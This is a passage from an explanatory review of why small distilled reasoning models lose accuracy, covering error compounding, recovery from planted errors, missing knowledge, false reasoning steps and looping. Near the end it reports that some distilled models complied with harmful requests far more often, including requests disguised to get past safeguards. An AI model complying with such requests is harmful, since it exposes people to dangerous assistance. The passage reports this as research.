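A common explanation for why small distilled models can get worse is that longer reasoning gives errors more chances to occur and spread. Errors would compound this way if models never corrected them, but models do correct some. In competition mathematics, inserting a false conclusion early in the reasoning sharply lowers accuracy, while most models handle long chains of simple logic with little difficulty. The evidence on common-sense questions is much more limited.

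### The simple formula

The best-known version of the argument is about tokens, and Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace it to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It works the same way for steps of reasoning. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e when all earlier steps were right, and a single error ruins the answer. The chance of getting through n steps is then

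accuracy = (1 − e) × (1 − e) × … × (1 − e) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 2% error rate per step, a 3-step chain succeeds 94% of the time and a 40-step chain 45% of the time. If a small model answered an everyday question in 3 steps before training on long traces and in 40 steps afterward, its accuracy would fall by about half according to the formula, even though its error rate per step had not changed.

People usually list three assumptions behind the formula: errors are equally likely at every step, independent of one another, and fatal. Errors don't have to be independent if each step has the same chance of success when all the earlier steps are correct, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows for a similar product. The assumption that errors are fatal matters more, because a model that notices its mistake can still reach the right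 answer.

The formula also treats every step as necessary. If a model has the answer after 3 steps and spends the other 37 checking it, an error during the checking does no harm unless it makes the model change its answer.

In the formula, an early error is no worse than a late one, since an error at either step 2 or step 39 makes the final answer wrong. If the model can repair errors, an early one should even be less harmful, because more steps remain in which to catch it. Early errors are especially harmful only under some further condition, for example if the model treats what it has already written as correct and builds on it.

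### Adding recovery

Suppose that a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with chance e at each step, and that a wrong line returns to a correct one with chance r. After one more step,

new share correct = share correct × (1 − e) + share wrong × r

The share stops changing when as many lines go wrong as recover, which gives

long-run share correct = r ÷ (e + r)

The rates in this table are illustrations, not measurements. Every line of reasoning starts out correct.

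| Error rate (e) | Recovery rate (r) | Correct after 3 steps | Correct after 40 steps | Long run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0% | 94% | 45% | 0% |
| 2% | 2% | 94% | 60% | 50% |
| 2% | 10% | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| 5% | 10% | 87% | 67% | 67% |
| 5% | 2% | 86% | 32% | 29% |

With any recovery at all, accuracy levels off above zero. From a baseline of e = 2% and r = 10%, raising the error rate to 5% lowers accuracy after 40 steps by about 17 points, while cutting the recovery rate to 2% lowers it by about 24. A small model may therefore lose accuracy because it repairs too few errors, not only because it makes more of them. After 3 steps, the recovery rate makes almost no difference, so poor recovery could go unnoticed until a model writes long answers.

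Recovery depends on checks that catch errors. Liu and colleagues analyse a procedure that checks each step, tries again if the check rejects it, and keeps the first version that passes. The chance of completing N steps without keeping an error is at least

[(1 − ρᴿ) × (1 − α)]ᴺ

where ρ is the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, R is the number of attempts allowed per step, and α is the highest chance that a step which passes is wrong. Allowing more attempts shrinks ρᴿ but leaves α unchanged. If α is 2%, even unlimited attempts guarantee only 45% over 40 steps, the same as the simple formula. To guarantee 90%, α would have to be below about 0.26%.

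These guarantees assume an external check and describe the worst case, in which later steps cannot repair an error that the check misses. A model can also miss errors when it reviews its own work. In Luo and colleagues' arithmetic example, the student model repeated its faulty addition and marked it "Correct".

### When only a few steps are risky

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the simple formula fails because errors are not equally likely everywhere. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict from what came just before. A few key tokens, such as a factual claim or the word "not", carry most of the risk. They replace the single error rate with two:

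accuracy ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. Suppose an answer contains four key tokens, each with a 5% risk of error, and the other tokens carry almost no risk. Its accuracy is then 0.95⁴, or about 81%, regardless of its length. Extra length lowers accuracy only if it adds key tokens. In the car wash question, the key tokens included the model's statement of its goal.

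The general evidence for the model is indirect. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, but a language model is not necessarily likely to get those tokens wrong.

They also point out that taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 17.9 points, which they consider incompatible with uniform errors. It isn't clear why, because if errors occurred at random, different attempts would go wrong in different places and the correct answer could still be the most common one. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one test.

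### When accuracy falls faster than the formula

The two-rate model predicts higher accuracy on long answers than the simple formula does. On some repetitive tasks, though, accuracy falls even faster than the simple formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three tasks that repeat one operation many times. The simplest task was to replace each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The other two were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models had no tools such as calculators, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

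A constant error rate failed to fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high on short strings and then collapsed, at a characteristic length that ranged from 7 to 344 positions. Hou and colleagues describe the fall with the formula

accuracy = exp(−β × N × αᴺ⁻¹)

where N is the number of positions, β is the initial error rate and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each extra position. (This α is unrelated to the one for checks.) When α is exactly 1, the formula reduces to a constant error rate. Invented values of β = 0.1% and α = 1.05 show how much a small excess over 1 matters:

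| Positions | Constant error rate (α = 1) | Growing error rate (α = 1.05) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 95% | 58% |
| 80 | 92% | 2% |

Other curves with a similar shape fit the data about equally well, so the collapse is better established than this particular formula.

Compounding errors are an unlikely explanation for the collapse because of how the answers are scored. One wrong letter fails the whole answer, so later errors cannot lower the score further. The chance of making the *first* error must therefore rise as the task gets longer. A model might lose its place in a long string, for example. Errors could still have compounded in the working that some models did before answering, and Hou and colleagues leave the cause open.

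The result suggests that an error rate estimated on short problems may not hold for long ones. It is less relevant to everyday questions, where a long chain of thought rarely repeats one operation hundreds of times.

### Planting an error at the start

A more direct test is to put an error into a model's reasoning and see whether the model recovers. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, using DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student and Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. They first collected 64 reasoning traces per problem from each model. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, since that word often marks a change of approach. Such a step can be a whole attempt at the problem, much longer than a step in the simple formula.

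Each first step was judged by stopping the model there and having it answer. When the student's answer at that point was wrong, its final answer after the full reasoning was less likely to be right by about 40 percentage points on average, with a difference of 43 points on hard problems and 33 on easier ones. Grouping problems by difficulty removes only part of the effect of hard questions, because difficulty still varies within each group.

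The planted errors give stronger causal evidence. Liao and colleagues took a correct solution that the model had written and deleted the sentences that stated the answer outright. They left the rest unchanged in one version, and in the other they changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then gave the model each version as the start of its own reasoning, added "Alternatively" and let it continue.

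| Model | Final accuracy after correct start | Final accuracy after altered start | Drop (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek's 7-billion student | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |

DeepSeek's distilled model kept almost every correct start but repaired few wrong ones. It wrote only about 1,000 more tokens in either case, so it usually seems to have accepted the solution it was given. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 more tokens and repaired somewhat more of the wrong starts, but it failed to reach the right answer after 28.6% of the correct ones. Reconsidering a solution can introduce errors as well as fix them, so a model that recovers from more wrong starts may also fail after more correct ones.

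This is a hard test because the planted error is in the conclusion of an otherwise sound solution. An ordinary early mistake would usually leave more signs that something was wrong.

Liao and colleagues also built a test called LaBoR from 53 competition problems, each paired with a flawed first step written by DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. They kept only flawed steps that neither this student nor the 14-billion-parameter one recovered from. They gave eight open reasoning models each problem with and without the flawed step. Most scored between 3.7 and 11.4 points lower with it, a difference of two to six problems out of 53. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, showed no drop.

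These losses are far smaller than those in the first experiment. However, even Qwen3-235B solved only 47.2% of these problems, and a model cannot lose much accuracy on problems it would have failed anyway.

Two other models in the test were made by further training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. Both solved more problems than the student when they started fresh, but their accuracy fell more with the flawed steps, by about 9.5 points each compared with the student's 3.7. That is five problems each versus two, so the difference could be luck. Still, it is a reason not to assume that training that raises accuracy also improves recovery.

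### How often models recover from their own errors

Planted errors may differ from those that models make themselves. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones from the same families, all with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o read each response, with the correct answer to hand, and marked failures such as invalid inferences, factual errors and skipped steps. The recovery rate is the share of responses with at least one failure that still ended in the right answer:

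| Test | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logic in short passages) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On the first two tests, reasoning models recovered more than twice as often. On MMLU-Pro, they also made invalid inferences in more of their responses (51.1% versus 41.4%). So longer reasoning can contain more errors and still end in more correct answers, contrary to the simple formula.

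The reversal on LogiQA2 probably has little to do with repairing errors. Skipping a necessary step counts as a failure, and so does reaching the right answer by wrong reasoning. An instruction-tuned model that takes a shortcut to the right answer therefore counts as having recovered, even if it corrected nothing. The instruction-tuned models took shortcuts in 34.2% of their LogiQA2 responses, compared with 20.3% for the reasoning models, and had higher accuracy overall. The rates also describe whole responses, so they are not estimates of the per-step chance r.

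Visible self-correction seems to help. Qwen3-4B answered 250 mathematics problems eight times each with thinking on, and attempts that contained a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same problem. Expressions of doubt made no difference. Problem difficulty cannot explain the 27-point gap because the comparison is within each problem, but a self-correction may be a sign that an attempt was already going well.

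Small size alone does not prevent useful self-correction. In Qwen3 models that read images as well as text, self-correction was associated with a 30.0-point advantage at 2 billion parameters but only 5.9 points at 32 billion. Those figures compare different questions, so part of the difference may come from difficulty. The study did not compare any model before and after distillation, so it is unclear whether copying long traces teaches a small student to recover from errors as the teacher does or only to write "wait".

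### Chains of 128 steps

If small models failed mainly because errors accumulate over many steps, they should also fail on a long enough chain of trivial steps. In November 2026, Islam and colleagues tested this with chains of rules linking meaningless names, such as "if the first holds, the second holds" and "if the second holds, the third holds." Each model was told that the first holds and had to decide whether the last does. The study covered 16 open models and chains of up to 128 steps, with 20 trials at each length.

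Fourteen of the 16 models still scored 95% to 100% at 128 steps, including the very small Gemma 4 E2B at 95%. If any single error made the final answer wrong, a score of 95% would require a per-step error rate of about 0.04%. At a rate of 2%, accuracy would be under 8%. The two exceptions were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 85%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70%. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 95%, so scores did not rise steadily with size. With only 20 trials, the weakest model's true accuracy could be from 48% to 86%.

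The correct answer to every chain was "True", so a model could get a perfect score without following any of the rules. The seven instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 output tokens, too few to write out 128 steps, so their perfect scores provide no evidence about errors in written reasoning.

Models did much worse with contradictory rules. Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a middle link in a five-step chain, and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. The instruction-tuned models scored almost zero, as would a model that always answers "True". The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

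Some of these failures may come from models interpreting the question differently. The prompt didn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when the rules conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is defensible. But most of the reasoning models gave different answers to the two kinds of question. That makes their high scores on long chains more believable, and those scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that length alone causes failure.

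The rules in everyday reasoning rarely fit together perfectly, so a model has to notice when one consideration overrides another. For example, a car wash may be close enough to walk to, but someone who wants their car washed still has to drive there. In this respect, the contradictory chains are closer to common sense than the long ones, even though they use meaningless names.

### Longer answers and harder questions

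Wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, as Boizard and colleagues found with their student models. Hard questions lead to both long answers and wrong ones, so this does not prove that length causes errors.

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tests models on puzzles about trains. A model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "eastbound trains have a long car". The test has 1,000 puzzles, divided equally among four levels of difficulty. Helff and colleagues sorted the answers of DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student into ten groups by length. Accuracy fell from 96% for the shortest answers to 0% for the longest, and they concluded that a long answer is often a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

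The same student solved 98% of the basic puzzles, 67% of the easy ones, 8% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Harder puzzles generally took more tokens. Suppose length had no effect at all, but every basic puzzle got a shorter answer than every easy one, every easy puzzle a shorter answer than every medium one, and so on. The results would look much like the real ones:

| Group, from shortest to longest answers | Actual accuracy | Expected from difficulty alone |
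|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 96% | 98% |
| 2 | 87% | 98% |
| 3 | 87% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% |
| 5 | 42% | 67% |
| 6 | 7% | 8% |
| 7 | 2% | 8% |
| 8 | 0% | 6% |
| 9 | 0% | 4% |
| 10 | 0% | 4% |

The real order of the answers was surely less tidy, and length may have had some effect within each level. But nearly the whole decline could have come from difficulty. To separate the two, researchers have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions. Helff and colleagues' other results allow this for a few models:

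| Model and setting | Average tokens per puzzle | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini, low effort | 770 | 91% | 81% | 25% | 9% |
| o4-mini, standard effort | 3,980 | 93% | 88% | 52% | 13% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 4,620 | 98% | 96% | 40% | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 1,590 | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | 8,210 | 35% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking off | 4,450 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
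| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking on | 5,570 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's o4-mini generated five times as much text at standard effort as at low effort and solved more puzzles at every difficulty level. High effort improved results further, except on the medium puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, also did much better with thinking turned on.

Only Qwen3-0.6B fits the pattern of a small model doing much worse with reasoning, as its score fell from 30% to 4% with thinking on. Its answers were only a quarter longer, so length is unlikely to explain the drop. Failure to finish doesn't explain it either, because 98% of its answers contained a properly written rule. The problem must have been in the content of its reasoning, which a token count doesn't measure.

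Cutting answers short also varies their length while keeping the model and questions the same. This helped Qwen3-8B on stories about beliefs, but lowered accuracy for Boizard and colleagues' student models and barely helped Kim and colleagues' student models. If accumulated errors were the main problem, shorter answers should have helped more consistently.

Stopping early can help even if early errors don't compound. In Zhang and colleagues' test of very easy questions, some models mentioned the right answer and later abandoned it. Stopping early would prevent this kind of late error.

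### What exists for common sense

Standard common-sense tests are poorly suited to measuring whether early errors compound, because their questions need few steps. Questions in CommonsenseQA required fewer than two skills on average. With two necessary steps and a 2% error rate per step, the simple formula gives an accuracy of 96%. Compounding could greatly reduce accuracy on such questions only if a model adds unnecessary steps.

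*ACCORD* (2025) generates common-sense questions with a controlled number of reasoning steps, beyond the usual one or two. The questions are counterfactual, so the model must reason from assumptions that differ from reality. The accuracy of leading models fell below random guessing after only a moderate increase in complexity.

Accumulated errors alone would not normally produce a score below chance, because a model that lost track of its reasoning and picked an option at random would score at chance level. To score lower, it has to favour particular wrong options, perhaps because they are true in the real world. The number of steps a question requires also differs from the number a model writes, so a fall in accuracy on more complex questions does not show what happens when a model reasons at length about a simple one.

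The missing experiment would compare a small distilled student with the model it started from on simple everyday questions, the kind on which the small models are supposed to have got worse. Researchers could measure each model's recovery rate by planting a false first step, such as "the sieve will hold the melted water", and counting how often the model corrects it. They could measure the error rate by having both models continue from the same correct reasoning for different numbers of tokens and counting how often each abandons it.

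## Missing knowledge, false statements and unfinished answers

A small distilled model can also get worse because it lacks a fact that the question depends on, makes more false statements in each step, or never reaches an answer. These problems can occur without one error leading to the next. Researchers have observed all three, though mostly in tests of trivia, medicine and mathematics.

### Missing knowledge

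A mathematics problem usually states the facts it depends on, and the solver supplies general methods. In a common-sense question, the model also has to supply the facts, for example that ice melts and water runs through a sieve.

Missing knowledge lowers accuracy no matter how long the answer is. Suppose a question requires two unrelated facts and a model has an 80% chance of having learned each. The chance that it has learned both is 64%, whether it writes 3 steps or 40. If errors compounded with each step, the 40-step answer would be less likely to be correct.

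In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek's distilled models on tests that require different amounts of knowledge. One test, MuSiQue, has questions that combine several facts, such as who was mayor of the town where a certain author was born. The models had to answer from memory.

| Test (score in %) | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama student, 70 billion | Qwen student, 32 billion | Llama student, 8 billion |
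|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 73.3 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 42.2 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 76.4 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 71.9 |
| Temporal Sequences (schedules) | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 81.5 |
| MuSiQue, exact answers | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| MuSiQue, with partial credit | 27.5 | 21.6 | 11.0 | 4.4 |

The two largest students scored similarly on mathematics, logic and schedules, but the 70-billion-parameter one gave five times as many exact answers on MuSiQue. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters affects memorised knowledge more than reasoning. However, these two students come from different model families. The conclusion also fits poorly with another of their experiments, in which removing half of the 70-billion-parameter student's weights halved its number of exact answers on MuSiQue but cut its AIME score by almost two thirds.

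The comparison does not show that distillation removed any knowledge, because it leaves out the students' original models. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did test the original models in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, using TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions.

| Student | TriviaQA, original → student | SimpleQA, original → student |
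|---|---:|---:|
| Llama, 8 billion | 63.2% → 47.2% | 7.2% → 3.9% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 64.3% → 58.6% | 5.1% → 5.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 64.1% → 63.0% | 9.7% → 7.4% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 74.1% → 75.2% | 21.9% → 16.9% |

Before distillation, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had far more factual knowledge than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, so distillation probably did not cause most of the gap on MuSiQue. On TriviaQA, the smallest distilled model lost 16 points and the two largest barely changed. Four models that had reinforcement learning after imitation training gained 2.2 to 4.0 points on TriviaQA, so reasoning training does not always weaken recall.

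A wrong answer to a trivia question also does not prove that the model has lost the fact. Yao and colleagues found that one of DeepSeek's Qwen students repeated the same flawed idea in 17.9% of its wrong TriviaQA answers, sometimes until it reached its output limit. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama student did so equally often, this repetition could explain at most about 9 of the 16 points it lost.

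### Separating knowledge from skill

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) invented facts and a skill so that they could test the two separately. Each fact was a table matching pairs of digits to random digits, which a model could only memorise. The skill was combining results from the tables in a branching order, which requires keeping one result while working out another. The students, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, had already learned 20 tables and could apply them one after another. Some teachers then learned five new tables, and others learned the branching skill.

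In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Students of skilled teachers solved 79.1% of problems with unfamiliar branching structures, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of teachers with new facts answered only 13.1% of simple questions about those facts.

The difference came mainly from how the training measured disagreement between teacher and student. KL divergence gives different results depending on which model's probabilities come first. The usual choice in on-policy distillation weights each token by the student's probability, so a correct token with almost no probability under the student contributes almost nothing. Weighting by the teacher's probability raised a 4-billion-parameter student's recall from 11% to 54%. Ordinary reasoning distillation already penalises the student heavily for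 giving the teacher's choice a very low probability, so it can teach facts, but only those that appear in the traces. Mathematics traces probably contain few facts about daily life.

Each problem is recognisable from the students' working. A student without the facts followed the steps in the right order but looked up wrong numbers, while one without the skill looked up the right numbers but combined them in the wrong order.

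Distillation can improve a very small model's reasoning but weaken its recall of facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) covers a model with 1 billion parameters, distilled after general pretraining but before instruction tuning. The distilled model was better at reasoning but worse at recalling facts than a copy that just continued to predict text, even though its larger teachers had more factual knowledge than it did.

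*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student with the general Qwen2.5-7B after both had the same medical training. The student answered 38.1% of medical questions correctly, against 52.8% for the general model. Another model checked their steps against textbooks and found 56.5% of the student's steps factually sound, against 63.4% of the general model's. The two were closer on how much each step helped towards the answer, scoring 2.25 and 2.35. These results suggest that knowledge is the larger problem, but distillation may not be the cause, because the student started from a mathematics model.

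Another test is to supply the missing information. In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7% in an experiment on the quality of search results, which suggests that its main difficulty was finding facts. But small models may also struggle to use the facts they are given. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters needed reasoning training on the subject before they could make good use of retrieved text.

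None of these studies tests everyday facts, which are probably harder to lose than trivia because they come up so often in ordinary text. The car wash question also showed that a model can have learned a fact and still not use it.

### More false statements in shorter answers

A model's reasoning steps can become less reliable even as its final answers improve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a medical model. The student, Qwen3-8B, learned from 20,356 explanations written by the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models had thinking off, so the student learned from fairly short explanations rather than long reasoning traces. The questions came from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam.

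Accuracy on 1,273 test questions rose from 72.9% to 76.3%. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. They then split one answer per question into steps and had judges label each step separately as correct, false or uncertain. The table shows the share of false steps, excluding uncertain ones.

| Judge | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
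|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-K2.6 (main judge) | 17.3% | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| GLM-4-32B | 6.9% | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 12.7% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| First clinical expert | 4.4% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| Second clinical expert | 8.3% | 23.7% | 36.6% |

The two experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. GLM and Hunyuan gave no verdict on more than half of the steps, so their figures mainly cover clear cases. The judges disagree about how many steps were false, but all found more after distillation.

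The average answer shrank from 8.8 steps to 7.0, so longer answers cannot explain the increase in false steps. By the main judge's counts, the average number of false steps per answer rose from 2.4 to 3.2, while correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. The share of false steps also rose by at least 10 percentage points at every position, including the beginning of the answer, where there are few earlier mistakes to build on.

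The largest increase was in steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, where the share of false steps rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. This probably overstates the problem, because the main judge could see the correct answer and may have marked reasonable hypotheses as false when they pointed to a different diagnosis. With the answer hidden, the share rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could be due to chance. The overall increase remained large, from 28.8% to 46.2%.

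Jiang and colleagues also checked whether writing style explained the result. They rewrote the original student's steps as smooth prose and the distilled student's steps as numbered outlines, and the gap remained. About a quarter of the increase came from a small set of explanations that the teacher wrote with access to the correct answer. Even on questions that both versions of the student answered correctly, false steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after distillation.

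Answers could improve because the student often already gave the correct option before distillation, just not most often. On 196 questions, the correct option had been the second most common of its 64 answers, and distillation made it the most common on 123 of them. The steps on those 196 questions still became less accurate. The researchers suggest that the student learned to choose better answers and to write like an expert, but didn't learn the knowledge behind each claim. In one example, it confused a reduced ability to dilute urine with a reduced ability to concentrate it, yet chose the right option.

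The effect depends on the subject and the student model. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test closer to common sense, the share of false steps hardly changed (9.2% before and 8.6% after). Mistral-7B, which started with much weaker medical knowledge, made fewer false statements after distillation. The audit shows that steps can get worse without getting more numerous, but Jiang and colleagues tested no student below 7 billion parameters, so the audit doesn't establish that this is why small models lose common sense.

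### Answers that never arrive

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, describe small models that copy the form of long reasoning without its logic. One model had to describe a computer science degree without using the words "computer" or "science". It produced a workable description but kept proposing alternatives and never gave an answer. Another model got stuck repeating a phrase about seating people around a circle.

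Their highest rates of unfinished answers came after preference tuning, not imitation. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave no answer in the required format.

| Task | After imitation | After preference tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| Planning | 1.8% | 93.6% |
| Following English instructions | 1.7% | 90.9% |

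Yin and colleagues built the training examples behind the first column by searching through many partial solutions, so even that column does not measure ordinary reasoning distillation. They also trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary traces from a reasoning model. These models lost 0.7 to 6.2 points on grade-school mathematics but 32 to 48 points on following English instructions. Unfinished answers may explain much of the larger loss, but the researchers do not report how many there were.

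*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer as looping if it repeated the same 30-token passage at least 20 times. On AIME problems at low temperature, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 76% of its answers and its 32-billion-parameter student in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for its teacher. Loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the students' answers were still longer than the teacher's.

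They suggest that students loop when a useful next step is hard to learn and repeating something is easy. Suppose a teacher makes progress 70% of the time and repeats earlier work 30%. If a student cannot tell which of five possible steps would make progress, it splits the 70% among them and gives each 14%. Repeating earlier work is then the most likely single choice, and at a temperature of zero the student picks it every time.

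A loop can start without an earlier mistake. In one case, the researchers gave the teacher the student's reasoning from just before the loop, and the teacher made progress from there, so the text up to that point was not beyond repair. Other loops begin with an error. One student repeatedly made the same mistake about divisibility, reached a contradiction and started again.

Loops are less common outside mathematics. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found them in 7.5% of the answers that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student gave on SuperGPQA, a test covering many academic subjects, compared with 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found no clear link between looping and model size, but their DeepSeek students all had at least 7 billion parameters, so they could have missed a problem specific to smaller models.

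Unfinished answers can lower accuracy by no more than their share of all answers. They explained much of the loss in Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments. But DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model finished nearly all its answers to the very easy questions in S1-Bench, so most of its errors there must have another cause.

### Telling the causes apart

These causes can occur together. A missing fact may lead to a false statement that later steps may build on. To tell them apart, researchers would need to run the following tests on both the distilled student and the model it started from.

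| Possible cause | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | The first steps are as accurate as before, but longer reasoning on the same question lowers accuracy | Vary the length of the reasoning without retraining, and plant an early error to measure recovery |
| Missing knowledge | The student gets the fact wrong even when asked for it directly | Ask for each fact separately, then add the facts to the original question |
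| Unused knowledge | The student gives the fact when asked directly but does not use it in the original question | Add a hint that contains no new fact |
| More false statements per step | Even the first steps get worse, and answers need not be longer | Give both models the same correct opening and check only the next step |
| Unfinished answers | Most of the loss comes from answers that loop or reach the token limit | Compare scores on questions that both models finish, then raise the limit or let another model continue |

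## Changes in training and use that reduce the losses

Models can recover some lost abilities by thinking less before they answer, and they lose less when their training text is closer to what they would have written themselves. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on common-sense questions. Each remedy that works is also evidence about what caused the loss. For example, if an ability returns without retraining, it must still have been in the model's weights.

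### Thinking less before answering

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) compared four distilled models with the instruction-tuned models they started from. They measured helpfulness with tests of knowledge, language and instruction following, and harmlessness by how often a model refused harmful requests. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, the distilled models scored 12.9 to 39.9 points lower than those starting models.

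The researchers then changed how the models thought, without retraining them:

- Zero-Thinking closes the thinking section before the model writes anything in it.
- Less-Thinking cuts the reasoning off after a fixed share of its length, from 10% to 90%.
- Summary-Thinking has GPT-4o condense the model's finished reasoning, and the model answers from the summary.

| Score in % | Before distillation | Full thinking | Zero-Thinking | Summary-Thinking |
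|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge)** | | | | |
| OpenThinker-7B | 54.4 | 39.0 | 16.0 | 42.7 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 67.1 | 58.1 | 44.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 67.1 | 43.8 | 48.4 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek's 70-billion student | 70.5 | 71.6 | 41.2 | 63.1 |
| **Harmful requests refused** | | | | |
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2 | 37.3 | 79.8 | 50.8 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0 | 46.0 | 88.5 | 65.0 |
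| s1.1-32B | 95.0 | 49.4 | 64.8 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek's 70-billion student | 95.6 | 89.2 | 99.2 | 93.5 |

Switching thinking off with Zero-Thinking restored 73% of the lost refusals in OpenThinker-7B, 87% in OpenThinker-32B and 34% in s1.1-32B. These models could still refuse, but their reasoning often led them to comply. Zero-Thinking can also make a model refuse more often than the model it came from. On a second set of harmful requests, disguised to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's student refused 89.1% with Zero-Thinking, compared with 19.5% for the original model.

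On MMLU-Pro, Zero-Thinking made three of the four models worse. This drop does not prove that they had lost knowledge, because they had never been trained to answer with an empty thinking section. With a GPT-4o summary of its reasoning, s1.1-32B scored 69.6%, slightly above the model it was trained from. Its 23-point loss therefore probably came from its long reasoning rather than from missing knowledge, though GPT-4o may have corrected some mistakes while summarising. On IFEval, the same kind of summary restored only 42% of the model's loss.

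With Less-Thinking, the best stopping point varied from test to test and usually came before the end of the full reasoning. Zhao, Sui and colleagues recommend adaptive reasoning, in which a model adjusts its thinking to the task. But they compared fixed percentages of the reasoning after the fact, so they did not show that a model could choose the right amount in advance. Gong and colleagues' rule of stopping before the third "wait" can be applied while the model is answering, but its results on tests of social understanding were mixed.

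In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models without a thinking phase to state the answer immediately and then justify it. The justification comes too late to influence the answer, so any improvement must come from the instruction. The average relative gain was 4.5% on MMLU-Pro and 3.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Gains varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 27.5% to 37.2% on MMLU-Pro, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 gained one percentage point.

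The experiment shows that a direct-answer score can understate a model's knowledge, so a distilled student's low score with thinking off could reflect the prompt as well as its training. But the experiment tested ordinary models rather than damaged students, so it does not show that the instruction repairs losses from distillation.

### Traces that suit the student

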